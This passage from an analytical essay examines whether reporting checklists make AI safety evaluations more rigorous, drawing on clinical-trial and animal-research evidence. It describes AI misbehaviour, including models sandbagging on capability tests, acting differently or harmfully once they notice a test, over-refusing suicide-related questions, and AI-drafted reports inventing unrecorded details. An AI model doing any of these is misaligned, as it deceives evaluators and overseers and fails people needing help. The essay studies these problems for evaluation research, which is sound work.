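| Adequate blinding | 16 (70%) | 16 (89%) |
| Intention-to-treat analysis | 9 (39%) | 13 (72%) |

Huwiler-Müntener and colleagues judged the trials' methods from the same reports they scored for reporting quality, so part of the apparent link between better reports and better trials comes from how they measured it. If a trial had good allocation concealment but its report never mentions it, the concealment counts as unclear and the report also loses marks for the omission.

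Their comparison of trials whose analysis was known is more useful. The median score was 15.0 for the 33 trials that used intention-to-treat analysis and 14.5 for the 14 that analysed patients by the treatment they received, a weaker method. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Among these trials, then, the completeness score doesn't help predict which used the better analysis. Most of the low-scoring reports also described trials with adequate blinding, and more than half of the high-scoring ones didn't show adequate concealment.

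The study is small and covers only placebo-controlled trials, which are probably better designed than most. It is still a direct reason not to treat a 10-point difference between two completeness scores as a difference in how well the testers worked.

### Why the answers differ

The table shows what each study found about trials whose papers were unclear about concealment. It omits Mhaskar and colleagues because their abstracts don't give a comparable figure.

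| Study | Trials | How the researchers checked | Adequate concealment when the paper was unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | One established cancer group | Protocols and the group's own data | 34 of 34 papers (100%) |
| Devereaux and colleagues | Trials in higher-impact journals | Authors' answers | 96% |
| Vale and colleagues | Cancer trials that shared patient data | Protocols, investigators' forms, patient records | 49 of 55 (89%) |
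| Hill and colleagues | 32 trials | Investigators' answers | 78% |
| Chan and Bhandari | Orthopaedic trials | Authors' answers, with about half replying | 41% |
| Pildal and colleagues, loose criteria | Nearly all published Copenhagen trials from two years | Protocols | 33 of 83 (40%) |
| Liberati and colleagues | Breast cancer trials | Investigators' answers | 11 of 47 (23%) |
| Pildal and colleagues, strict criteria | Nearly all published Copenhagen trials from two years | Protocols | 15 of 96 (16%) |

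Much of the difference comes from who ran the trials. The cancer groups had permanent statistical staff and central offices that assigned patients, so every trial used the same good procedure. The Copenhagen sample included whatever trials the local ethics committees approved, and only 17 of its 102 trials used central randomisation. The trials Devereaux and colleagues studied appeared in higher-impact journals than the Danish ones and may have been better run.

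The results also depend on which source a study treats as the truth. A study that relies on protocols will miss safeguards that researchers used without writing them down, while one that relies on researchers' answers may count safeguards that never existed. In two surveys that Pildal and colleagues cite, 42 of 49 investigators and 28 of 35 denied leaving any outcomes out of their papers, although their own protocols suggested otherwise.

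Devereaux and colleagues defended their interviews by arguing that many authors admitted to not blinding people, and would probably have been just as honest about concealment. Pildal and colleagues objected that researchers can admit to not blinding without embarrassment, because blinding is sometimes impossible, but have no excuse for failing to conceal the allocation. This is a good objection, but it can't explain everything, because Liberati and colleagues also relied on what investigators told them and got one of the lowest figures in the table.

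The results also depend on how strict the criteria are: in the Danish study, the same documents gave 16% under strict criteria and 40% under loose ones. The strict criteria required envelopes to be opaque, sealed and sequentially numbered, while a mention of sealed envelopes could satisfy the loose ones. For central randomisation, the strict criteria required more than a phone call to an office. The protocol or paper had to show, for example, that the staff there couldn't see upcoming assignments and that nobody could reverse one. None of the 17 Danish trials with central randomisation met this standard, but Soares and colleagues counted central randomisation as adequate in all their trials. Their 100% and the Danish 16% therefore partly measure different things. Liberati and colleagues accepted only central randomisation, so a trial with good envelopes would have failed.

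Some of the remaining variation probably comes from the age of the trials, the response rates and the wording of the questions. Nobody has run all these methods on a single set of trials, so how much each factor contributes is unknown.

### Which of these trials AI evaluations resemble

None of these studies looked at AI, so any comparison is an inference. Large AI developers resemble the cancer groups in having permanent teams that run the same tests on one model after another. A good procedure, once built, protects every later test whether or not the report mentions it. But the cancer groups were publicly funded, and outsiders approved their plans before the trials began. An AI developer usually tests a product it wants to sell, and the three whose reports Reed and colleagues scored never stated concretely which results would have changed their conclusions. The 100% from Soares and colleagues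 is therefore probably too high for AI.

The Chinese trials are a closer match in one respect, because AI evaluation is a young field and some testers may leave out a precaution without knowing they need it. For example, a team that doesn't realise it is a mistake to tune prompts on the final test questions won't think to report doing it. Wu and colleagues' finding about new drugs suggests that a safety test deserves more trust if a competent outsider approved the plan, although drug regulators have far more experience than anyone who reviews AI tests.

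Vlassov's suspicion about unattractive details may also have a parallel in Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The report lacked expert scores, which made its results look less worrying, although the omission may not have been deliberate.

Devereaux and colleagues' results on blinding suggest considering each unreported item separately. Every benchmark has some number of questions and every test uses some version of the model, so if a report omits these, the problem is in the reporting. Other steps are optional and expensive, such as recruiting experts for a baseline, paying virologists to check the autograder or fine-tuning a model to bring out its best performance, and teams in a hurry to release a model may well skip them. For these steps, the orthopaedic trials, at 41%, are probably a better starting point than the cancer groups, but applying results from clinical trials to AI evaluations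 is a guess.

Comparing AI safety reports with developers' internal records would replace that guess with a measurement. The AI audits in the previous section relied on published material, and SecureBio's retest of o1 and o3 checked the models' scores, not what OpenAI's testers had done.

A direct comparison could follow the Danish design. One team would list the steps that a set of model reports don't mention, while another looked for those steps in the developers' test plans and logs. The logs would be better evidence than the protocols Pildal and colleagues had, because a protocol records what researchers intended, while a complete log contains the prompts, the model version, the number of attempts and the autograder's marks from the test itself. Developers would have to share their files, including those for tests that went badly, and a study limited to volunteers would have the same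 weakness as one limited to well-run cancer groups.

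## What happens when a checklist becomes compulsory

Published reports omit so much that a regulator might decide to make a checklist compulsory. If that happened, the invented developer whose whole report was two sentences long might add facts it already had, such as the number of questions. It might run a better test next time, with enough questions to settle whether the model falls below the 60% threshold. Or it might add that "experts validated the autograder", which is true but leaves out that most of the harmful answers they marked came from a different version of the model. A compulsory checklist can therefore lead to fuller reports, better studies, or reports that only look better, and any of these can raise a completeness score.

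Most research on checklists scores finished papers, which can show whether the reports became more complete. Finding out whether researchers also ran better studies would require checking protocols or laboratory records, as Pildal and colleagues did for the Copenhagen trials. None of the medical and animal studies below checked these records.

### Clinical trials and CONSORT

Medicine has the longest experience with reporting checklists. The CONSORT Group, which includes trial researchers and journal editors, published a checklist for reports of randomised trials in 1996 and revised it in 2001, 2010 and 2025. The current version has 30 items and a diagram for showing how many participants remained at each stage. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the latest revision drew on a survey of more than 300 people and a two-day meeting of 30 experts. New items cover how researchers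 involved patients or the public, assessed harms, handled missing data, and delivered the treatment in practice, which may differ from the plan. Authors should also state where readers can find the protocol.

Moher, Jones and Lepage (2001), in *Use of the CONSORT Statement and Quality of Reports of Randomized Trials*, compared 211 trial reports from 1994 and 1998, before and after the first version of CONSORT. Three of the journals, the *BMJ*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, had adopted CONSORT, and the fourth, *The New England Journal of Medicine*, had not formally done so. The average report in the adopting journals included 23.4 of 40 checklist items in 1994 and 27.1 in 1998. In the fourth journal, the average rose from 22.0 to 22.8. The share of reports with unclear allocation concealment fell from 61% to 39% in the adopting journals and from 69% to 61% in the other.

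Reports in the adopting journals also gained 0.4 points on a five-point scale of trial quality. This may reflect better reporting rather than better-run trials, because the reviewers scored the trials from the published papers. The clearest gain was on randomisation, where a team that had always randomised its patients properly would score higher once it described how.

*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a review of 50 evaluations of 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than others on 25 of 27 measures of reporting, but only five of the differences were statistically significant at the strict 1% level the reviewers used. Cochrane, which published the review, reports a gap of 0.68 standard deviations in the total score. If scores follow a bell curve, the average report in an endorsing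 journal was more complete than about 75% of reports in the others.

This is weaker evidence for compulsory checklists than it seems. A journal can "endorse" CONSORT just by recommending it in its instructions to authors. Careful researchers may also prefer journals that endorse it, in which case some of the gap would exist without the endorsement. Many of the evaluations also had low or unclear validity.

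*Quality of reporting and risk of bias* (Tikka, Verbeek and colleagues, 2021) examined 135 articles on trials in occupational health. Articles in journals that required authors to comply reported 52% of the CONSORT items on randomisation and concealment, compared with 21% in other journals. Trials with a low risk of bias also had fuller reports (61%) than trials with a high risk (28%). But the researchers judged the risk mainly from the same articles, so part of the link comes from how they measured it, as in the study by Huwiler-Müntener and colleagues. One admitted flaw was enough to rate a trial as high-risk, while a low-risk rating required information on both randomisation and concealment.

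Reporting in these journals did not clearly improve during the decade after the 2010 revision. The problem also persisted elsewhere. *Poor reporting quality of randomized controlled trials comparing treatments of COVID-19* found that 127 reports from the first year of the pandemic met 52% of the CONSORT items on average. Almost all of them stated their objectives adequately, but only four adequately described how the researchers carried out the randomisation.

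A completed checklist can also be wrong about the paper it accompanies. For *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (2018), Blanco, Biggane and colleagues randomly selected 12 trials from three journals that require authors to submit a checklist and then publish it. Six of the trials needed a specialised version of the checklist, but none used it. Among the other six, only one checklist fully matched the paper. One team ticked the item on concealment, but its paper said only that someone had picked a card "blindly" for each participant, which doesn't explain how the team kept the next assignment hidden. The sample is tiny, but it shows how a checklist can make a report look better without adding information, and an editor who sees the tick may feel no need to read the passage.

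### Animal research

Two large studies of animal research suggest very different things about what a journal can achieve. One tested the ARRIVE guidelines, a list published in 2010 of what to report about animal experiments. Many journals had endorsed the guidelines, with little apparent effect. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd*, which examined papers on anaesthesia, pain relief and animal welfare, found no significant difference in reporting in 2015 between journals that supported the guidelines and those that did not.

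Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (IICARus), tested a compulsory checklist, a stronger measure than endorsement. In 2015 they randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* into two groups. The journal told authors in one group that they had to complete an ARRIVE checklist, giving the page on which they had covered each item, before their manuscript could advance. The other group went through the usual process. Authors, editors and peer reviewers didn't know about the study. Trained reviewers scored the 672 manuscripts that the journal accepted, without knowing which group each came from.

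No paper in either group met all 38 parts of the guidelines. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant parts in the control group and 39.5% in the checklist group. The only significant improvement was in describing how the animals were kept, which 52% of papers did in the control group and 74% in the checklist group. Authors can easily add the temperature, lighting and type of food while revising a manuscript, but they can't add blinding once the experiment is over. The share of papers reporting blinded assessment was 19% in both groups.

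The study had enough papers to detect large improvements but could have missed small ones. For example, 7.5% of papers in the checklist group explained how the researchers chose the number of animals, compared with 3.5% in the control group. But the checklist also increased the median wait before a manuscript reached an academic editor from 9 days to 13.

The weak result probably has a lot to do with how the journal enforced the requirement. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. Authors who ignored the request for a checklist were asked once more, and then their manuscripts went forward anyway. Of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, 31 had no completed checklist, but excluding those papers made little difference to the results.

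The *Nature* journals had more success with a checklist they introduced in May 2013. During revision, authors in the life sciences had to indicate whether they had taken certain precautions against bias and where in the paper they discussed them. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared papers from before and after the change with papers on similar topics from other publishers. Assessors read copies with the dates and journal names removed. They focused on four items: randomisation, blinding, sample size calculations, and animals excluded from the analysis.

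Before the change, none of 203 *Nature* papers on animal experiments covered all the relevant items. Afterwards, 31 of 189 did (16.4%). The matching papers elsewhere stayed at about half a percent. A paper that covered three items and missed one counted as a failure, so the individual figures give a better idea of the change:

| Item | *Nature* papers after the change | Other publishers' papers from the same period |
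|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 68% | 12% |
| Blinding | 63% | 5% |
| Sample size calculation | 64% | 3% |
| Exclusions | 31% | 12% |

These figures count any statement about the precaution, including an admission that the researchers didn't take it. For blinding, the 63% consists of about 23% of papers that reported using it and 40% that reported not using it or otherwise addressed it. Before the change, 4% reported using it. So most of the improvement came from papers disclosing weak methods, which helps readers but didn't improve the experiments.

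Better experiments probably explain little of the rise from 4% to 23%. Authors first had to complete the checklist when revising a paper, after they had done most of the work. The study covers papers submitted in the first 18 months, too early for most laboratories to have planned new experiments around the checklist. Some authors had presumably used blinding all along and now had a reason to mention it. Others may have used the word for something less strict. The researchers saw only the published papers, so they couldn't tell these cases apart.

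The study wasn't randomised, so other editorial changes may have contributed. But Hair and colleagues attribute much of the difference from their own result to the *Nature* editors' heavy involvement in the new policy, while *PLOS ONE* did nothing further with the forms it collected.

### Machine learning

Machine-learning researchers later adopted checklists too, mainly because they had trouble repeating one another's results. By 2019, conferences such as NeurIPS, one of the largest in the field, were making reproducibility part of peer review or encouraging authors to share their code. NeurIPS also introduced a reproducibility checklist that year. These policies were based on a belief about which details matter, and few people had tested that belief.

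For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Raff tried to reimplement the methods in 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code. A paper counted as reproduced if most of its claims, usually at least 75%, held up in Raff's own implementation. Raff reproduced 162 papers (63.5%), then checked which of 26 paper features were linked to success.

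Ten features were significantly related to whether Raff could reproduce a paper. He was more likely to succeed if the paper gave its hyperparameters (the settings a researcher chooses before training a model), had more tables, and had fewer equations per page. Releasing code, naming the hardware and including an appendix made no significant difference. Because Raff deliberately avoided using released code, the result on code shows that researchers who share it don't necessarily explain their methods any better, not that sharing it is useless.

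A checklist that asked whether a paper includes pseudocode, an outline of a program in semi-ordinary language, would reward many of the papers that were hardest to follow. Raff needed six or more readings to implement about half (29 of 57) of the papers whose pseudocode was a terse list of steps, but only 22 of the 79 papers with no pseudocode.

The strongest link was with readability, and Raff reproduced every paper in the top category. But he measured readability by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a working draft of the method. A method that is hard to reimplement usually takes more readings, so the two measures overlap. The study also reflects one person's skills and interests. Of the 50 papers whose authors Raff contacted, he reproduced 22 of the 26 that got a reply and one of the 24 that did not. The replies may have supplied missing details, or only encouraged him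 to keep going.

Raff's 63.5% is much higher than an earlier estimate of 26%, which counted a paper as reproducible if it had certain features. The two studies covered different papers, so the gap doesn't directly measure error. But it is a reason not to treat a list of desirable details as if it were the outcome those details are supposed to produce.

Raff expected that encouraging authors to release code would not by itself make papers easier to reproduce independently. More recently, the audit by Gringras and Salahshoor found that disclosure in papers that test language models has improved only slowly.

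### Reports drafted with AI

All of Raff's papers predate AI models that can write fluent technical prose. A clear explanation used to take effort from someone who understood the work, so it was some evidence of care. An AI model can now write one from a few notes, and it can give a plausible answer to every item on a checklist whether or not the testers took the step. Clear writing and a completed checklist are therefore probably weaker evidence of a careful test than they were when Raff did his study.

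A developer that drafts its model report with AI could make it much fuller with little effort. The number of questions, the model version and the number of attempts are all in the test logs, and an AI with access to the logs can find them faster than a tired safety team can. These details resemble the ones about animal housing that authors added at *PLOS ONE*. The risk is in items that the logs don't cover. If the AI has no record of how the testers recruited the novices for a baseline, it might write that they were "recruited through standard procedures" or invent a number, which would fill the gap on the checklist but mislead the reader.

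The *Nature* journals' experience suggests that a checklist should accept "we did not do this" as an answer, as several STREAM criteria already do. The developer can tell the model to write "not done" or "not recorded" where the logs show nothing, and to attach the relevant log entry to every other answer. Someone who ran the test should then check the answers against the logs, because the model can also misread a log. This advice is an inference from human-written papers, so a developer should try it on an old evaluation before relying on it.

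AI could also help outsiders check reports. The researchers who studied the *Nature* checklist needed 17 months to score and reconcile fewer than 900 papers, which is too slow for a journal that wants to know whether its policy is working. They also tried software that searches papers for certain phrases, and its sensitivity and specificity were both above 80% for some precautions. As with the invented autograder, those rates still allow many false positives. If 23% of papers report blinding and both rates are exactly 80%, nearly half of the papers the software marks as reporting blinding will not actually report it. Current language models can probably do better than phrase-matching, but a regulator should still measure their error rates on safety reports.

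An AI model that compares a report with a checklist can find missing answers, but even a more capable model can't detect false ones without the logs. If a developer uses the same model to draft and check the report, the model may well accept its own vague phrases, much as autograders tend to favour answers from models in their own family.

### Checking, specific questions and consequences

The clearest evidence on what makes a checklist work comes from trials in which journals changed how they handled it. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, randomised 24 reports of clinical trials submitted to *BMJ Open*, all with a CONSORT checklist. For half of the manuscripts, a researcher who knew CONSORT well compared the checklist with the text on eight important items, and the editor sent the authors a list of exactly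 what to add. After revision, these papers reported an average of 7.01 of the eight items adequately, compared with 5.68 for the rest. The difference was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58) after adjusting for the manuscripts' initial completeness.

Both groups had filled in the form, so the gain came from having someone check it. The trial was small, one person did all the checking, and the researchers had to estimate final scores for six papers that the journal rejected. It is still better evidence about checking than the comparison between the *Nature* journals and *PLOS ONE*, which differed in many other ways.

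Less direct help did not work as well. In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) ran two randomised trials in which journals emailed peer reviewers a list of ten items to look for. In *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) compared authors who got writing templates with the guideline's items built in to authors who got only advice on which guideline to use. They found no reliable evidence that the templates helped.

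| Study | What the journal or researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hair and colleagues | Told authors to complete a checklist but didn't check it | 1 of 38 parts improved |
| Speich and colleagues, trial results | Reminded peer reviewers of ten items | 69.3% of items adequate, against 66.6% without reminders |
| Speich and colleagues, trial protocols | Reminded peer reviewers of ten items | 46.1%, against 45.6% |
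| Struthers and colleagues | Gave authors templates | No reliable improvement |
| Blanco and colleagues (2020) | Had an expert check eight items and request specific changes | 7.01 of 8 items adequate, against 5.68 |

The peer reviewers in the Speich trials may have had other things to look for, whereas the expert at *BMJ Open* had only one task, which took 87 minutes per paper on average. At the same pace, checking the 23 STREAM criteria that apply to an open-ended benchmark with a human baseline would take about four hours. That is little work compared with recruiting novices and virologists for the test itself.

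The wording of the questions also matters, because a checker can enforce an item only if two people would judge it the same way. In the *Nature* study, assessors agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper named the species of animal, but only 50% of the time, no better than chance, on whether the groups being compared had similar variance. Hair and colleagues also found that agreement varied widely between items, and recommend testing agreement while developing a guideline and keeping the number of items small. STREAM tested agreement before publication but kept 28 criteria.

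The requests at *BMJ Open* were also specific. In an example from the trial, the expert told authors to state who was blinded instead of just calling their study "double-blind". A checker should treat the invented developer's phrase "experts validated the autograder" the same way, and ask how many harmful answers the autograder caught, how many harmless ones it flagged, and which version of the model wrote them. A developer can't answer those questions with a stock phrase. If it has to answer them every time, it also has a reason to measure the error rates properly before the next test, which is the most plausible way for a reporting checklist to improve the testing itself.

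The evidence on penalties is thinner, because none of these studies varied the penalty alone. At *PLOS ONE*, authors could ignore the checklist and still get published. Even at *BMJ Open*, where the form was mandatory, editors occasionally sent out manuscripts without one. Authors who received the expert's requests had a reason to comply, because the journal had not yet accepted their papers. AI developers publish their own model reports, so usually no editor can hold one back. For companies that have signed the EU code, the AI Office comes closest to that role, because they must give it their reports. If the Office only confirms that each section is present, it will repeat what *PLOS ONE* did. To get the results seen at *BMJ Open*, its staff would have to read the answers and send inadequate ones back while the developer still has a reason to comply.

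## Full reports of weak evaluations

Even if the AI Office's staff read every answer and sent the vague ones back, they could end up with an excellent description of a poor test. If the hypothetical developer expanded its checkable write-up until it earned full marks under STREAM, a reader could find the number of questions, the prompts, the threshold and the autograder's agreement with experts. But full marks would not show that the answer key is right, or that a model that can name a faulty step could help rescue a real experiment.

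A developer could easily present a high completeness score as evidence of rigour. *Evaluation Cards* lists "adequacy not rigor" as the key limitation of its own score. A benchmark can get the same credit for its "known limitations" field whether the limitation is trivial or fatal. The score also leaves out decisions that rarely appear in published documents, such as pilot runs. The EvalEval Coalition doesn't turn the scores into grades or rankings, but a developer could do so in a press release. The statement "Our evaluations are 95% complete" might be true, but most readers would take it as a claim about the testing rather than the reporting.

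### A test that measures something else

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of the concepts they defined have no agreed definition. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem, with targets such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many used invented tasks, such as answering questions about fictional conversations to test whether a model can infer what other people believe.

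Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, and some of that evidence was weak, such as the authors' own suggestion that their design better captured what users wanted. The other 46.6% may include sound benchmarks, because the reviewers could count only the evidence a paper presented. The reviewers also had to use judgement, and when two people reviewed each of 46 randomly chosen papers, their agreement was only moderate (average kappa 0.52).

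A full description of a benchmark can still miss a fault in it. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark of AIME questions won't predict a model's performance on large numbers, where language models do worse. A developer could correctly report the source, number and format of the questions without noticing this problem.

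Biological tests have a similar problem. Batalis (2026) points out in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that a model's ability to spot errors planted in a published laboratory protocol isn't direct evidence that it can help a user troubleshoot a failed experiment. The invented developer's test has much the same weakness, because each question describes what went wrong and the model names the step at fault. A real novice may not know what went wrong and would still have to carry out the repair.

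Batalis doesn't consider this a criticism of the tests. A well-run test can be informative about its narrow task, and the mistake is to draw a broader conclusion from it. The invented test is easier than the real task in some ways, as a rule-out threshold requires. But a real user could send photographs and answer the model's follow-up questions, which might help the model more than a written description does, so a low score is less reassuring than it first appears.

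A virologist could expose this by comparing the questions with problems from real laboratories. Correlations between test scores can also help. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together across models (convergent validity), and the pattern should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). If models' scores on a virology test track their scores on general knowledge as closely as they track their scores on other virology tests, the test may mostly measure general ability. A developer can report these correlations, but they can still mislead if all the virology tests share a flaw, such as a multiple-choice format. A comparison with a more realistic setting is better. Bean and colleagues found such a comparison in 31.2% of papers.

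### Broken questions

A test can measure the right thing and still score correct answers as wrong on some questions. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 problems taken from the histories of open-source software projects. The model writes a fix for a reported bug, and automatic tests check whether it works. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after three engineers had independently reviewed each problem to remove faulty ones. OpenAI also tracks such abilities under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing dangerous capabilities.

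*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). In 49 cases, the tests required details that the fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests failed any solution without a function whose name the problem description never mentioned. In another 26 cases, the tests checked for things outside the description, such as fixes for two other bugs.

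The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with, which are more likely to be broken than the rest. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If the other 418 are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, which would leave a better model only about three points to gain.

In a dangerous-capability test, faults like these would tend to make a model look safer. Suppose that eight of the invented developer's 48 virology questions, about the same proportion, have wrong answers in the key, and that the model loses all eight marks. Without those questions, its score rises from 26 out of 48 (54%) to 26 out of 40 (65%). The undergraduates' average would also rise if they lost marks on the same questions, so the comparison might still hold, but a reader can't tell without knowing which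 questions are faulty.

Experts can review an evaluation's questions to find faulty ones, but reporting that they did so doesn't show that they found them all. OpenAI could truthfully have written in 2024 that three experts had reviewed every problem, though faulty ones remained. It is more informative to have experts recheck the questions that the model got wrong and to report how many were faulty. They should also recheck some that it got right, because a broken test can accept a bad answer as well as reject a good one.

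SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement benchmark OpenAI recommended to developers, had this problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Engineers marked 34.1% of the tasks as broken. For 9.4% of all tasks, their most common complaint was that the tests were too lenient, so incomplete fixes could pass. A model that failed all the other broken tasks couldn't have scored above about 75%, yet the best models reached 80.3%. They must have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or inadequate descriptions, perhaps by guessing or remembering what the tests required. The engineers may also have been too harsh on some tasks.

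### Questions the model has seen before

Part of the SWE-bench Verified score came from memory. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't explicitly call for. The model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from a later version of the software.

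OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem's wording. Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so in one case from the problem's ID number alone. OpenAI concluded that recent gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it the models had seen in training.

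Wan and colleagues found companies failing to disclose overlap between training data and test questions. This overlap is most dangerous in behaviour tests, where a model that has seen the scenario may give the approved response without behaving that way elsewhere. It also makes comparisons between two models less reliable, because the newer one may have seen more of the questions.

A report can include the results of questioning like OpenAI's, the date the testers wrote the questions, and the model's scores on questions that have never been public, such as those in SecureBio's private task set. But outsiders can't confirm that the questions were absent from the training data without access to it, and a model may have learned from a question it can't recite.

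### A model that notices the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Developers now measure it and publish the results, but these may not help a reader much. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, examines Anthropic's model report for Claude Mythos 5.2. For that report, Anthropic's investigator used tools for reading the model's internal activity to review each transcript from an automated behaviour audit, and a judge scored the transcript for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. In 43% of transcripts the score was 6 or higher, which means that the awareness seemed to influence a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%.

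cheema's complaint is that the report gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A reader who learns that 43% of the transcripts may be unrepresentative doesn't know whether to expect better or worse behaviour in real use, or by how much.

Two findings suggest that models can behave worse when they think they are being tested, contrary to what most people would guess. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Part of the explanation seems to be what a model thinks the test is for. Anthropic re-created real cybersecurity incidents in a simulation and found that two models still took harmful actions at concerning rates, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. Tests like these could make a model look more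 dangerous than it is. They could also reveal that a model might do the same damage to a real computer system if it mistook that system for a simulation.

In capability tests the worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately scores below its ability. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks a model could do this on a dangerous-capability test, whether or not people told it to. Anthropic also thinks models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. If the invented developer's model had sandbagged, the ten runs, the interval and the threshold would all look the same in the write-up, but the 54% would mean very little.

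Some of this can be seen in transcripts, because a model may write in its reasoning that the scenario looks artificial. But a model may also notice without writing anything, which is why Anthropic looked at internal activity. A developer can also run the same scenarios with and without the clues that give the test away, and publish both results. The most direct check is to compare the results with real use. In OpenAI's study, the test gave the wrong rate but was still useful for ranking models, since those that scored better on it tended to do better in real use.

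Developers hold most of the data on real use, so readers usually have to accept their account of it. The data also has gaps. OpenAI warns that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that safeguards hide what a model would have done without them. OpenAI also has new models continue real conversations, with identifying details removed. When a task involves tools, another model has to simulate their responses, and inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the setting is artificial.

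### Single prompts and refusal rates

Many behaviour tests send a model one harmful request at a time and count how often it refuses. Anthropic's guide *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) covers the weaknesses of this approach. It defines a "safety eval" as a test of whether a model's responses make harm more or less likely, so it is mainly about behaviour tests. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes the guide's argument that a model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a refusal test but fail a person in crisis who needed support and directions to human help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

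Single prompts also miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an example from the guide in which a user seeks help with a romance scam by claiming to be looking for a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation can reveal that the user is targeting vulnerable people. Anthropic has one AI model play the user and respond to the answers of the model under test. The tested model fails if any of its responses is inappropriate.

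This scoring rule makes conversation length an essential detail. A model with an independent 2% chance of a bad answer at each turn would fail about 10% of five-turn conversations and 18% of ten-turn ones. In practice the later turns are probably riskier, because the user is escalating. Two developers could therefore publish different failure rates for equally safe models because one ran longer conversations.

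Single-prompt results are a poor substitute for conversation results. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested commercial models both ways for Cisco, a networking and security company, and found that the two methods ranked the models differently. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that got past a model's safeguards. According to Cisco, the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models, and the differences went in both directions. Attacks on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite succeeded in 34% of single prompts but only 8% of conversations, the lowest conversation rate of any model. Gemini 3 Pro did well on single prompts but considerably worse in conversations. Cisco has a commercial interest in showing that models need more protection, but that interest does not easily explain differences in both directions.

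In August 2026, Transluce published a larger study of conversations, which evaluated 77 model variants. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic. Newer models responded much better than older ones when a user was obviously in crisis, but they still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. A test using only direct questions would have missed that weakness. Transluce also had special access to study how the API versions that most evaluators test differ from the chatbot apps that most people use. Even a full report of an API test can leave readers knowing little about the app.

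Outside researchers could rerun the evaluation with a different simulated user to see how much the result depends on the script. Readers also need some full transcripts, because the autograder may have misjudged them. Business Standard's account of the guide gives the example of an AI judge that rates an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even though it also contains harmful information. An autograder's error rate on single answers may not apply to long conversations.

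### What a written report can include

A report can hold the results of most of these checks, but readers usually need something outside the report to confirm them.

| Fault | What the developer can include | What readers still can't confirm from the report |
|---|---|---|
| The test measures something else | Sample questions, an expert's comparison with the real task, correlations with other tests | Whether the other questions are like the samples |
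| Broken questions | How many questions experts rechecked, and how many were faulty | Whether the experts missed any |
| Questions seen in training | When the testers wrote the questions, results on unpublished ones, attempts to make the model recite them | What was in the training data |
| The model notices the test | How often it noticed, and its behaviour with and without the clues | How often it noticed without any sign |
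| Single prompts or refusal counts | The number of turns, how the simulated user behaved, some full conversations | Whether the chosen conversations are typical |

Readers could answer more of these questions with complete transcripts. Including them would make a report enormous, but a developer can publish them separately when the content isn't dangerous. The invented developer could easily share the released version's answers to its 300 dangerous requests with a trusted reviewer, while Transluce's conversations contain over a million messages. A report can include an outside rerun only if it happens before publication. Otherwise, it can at most give enough detail for someone else to attempt one.

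### Whether full reporting brings the faults to light

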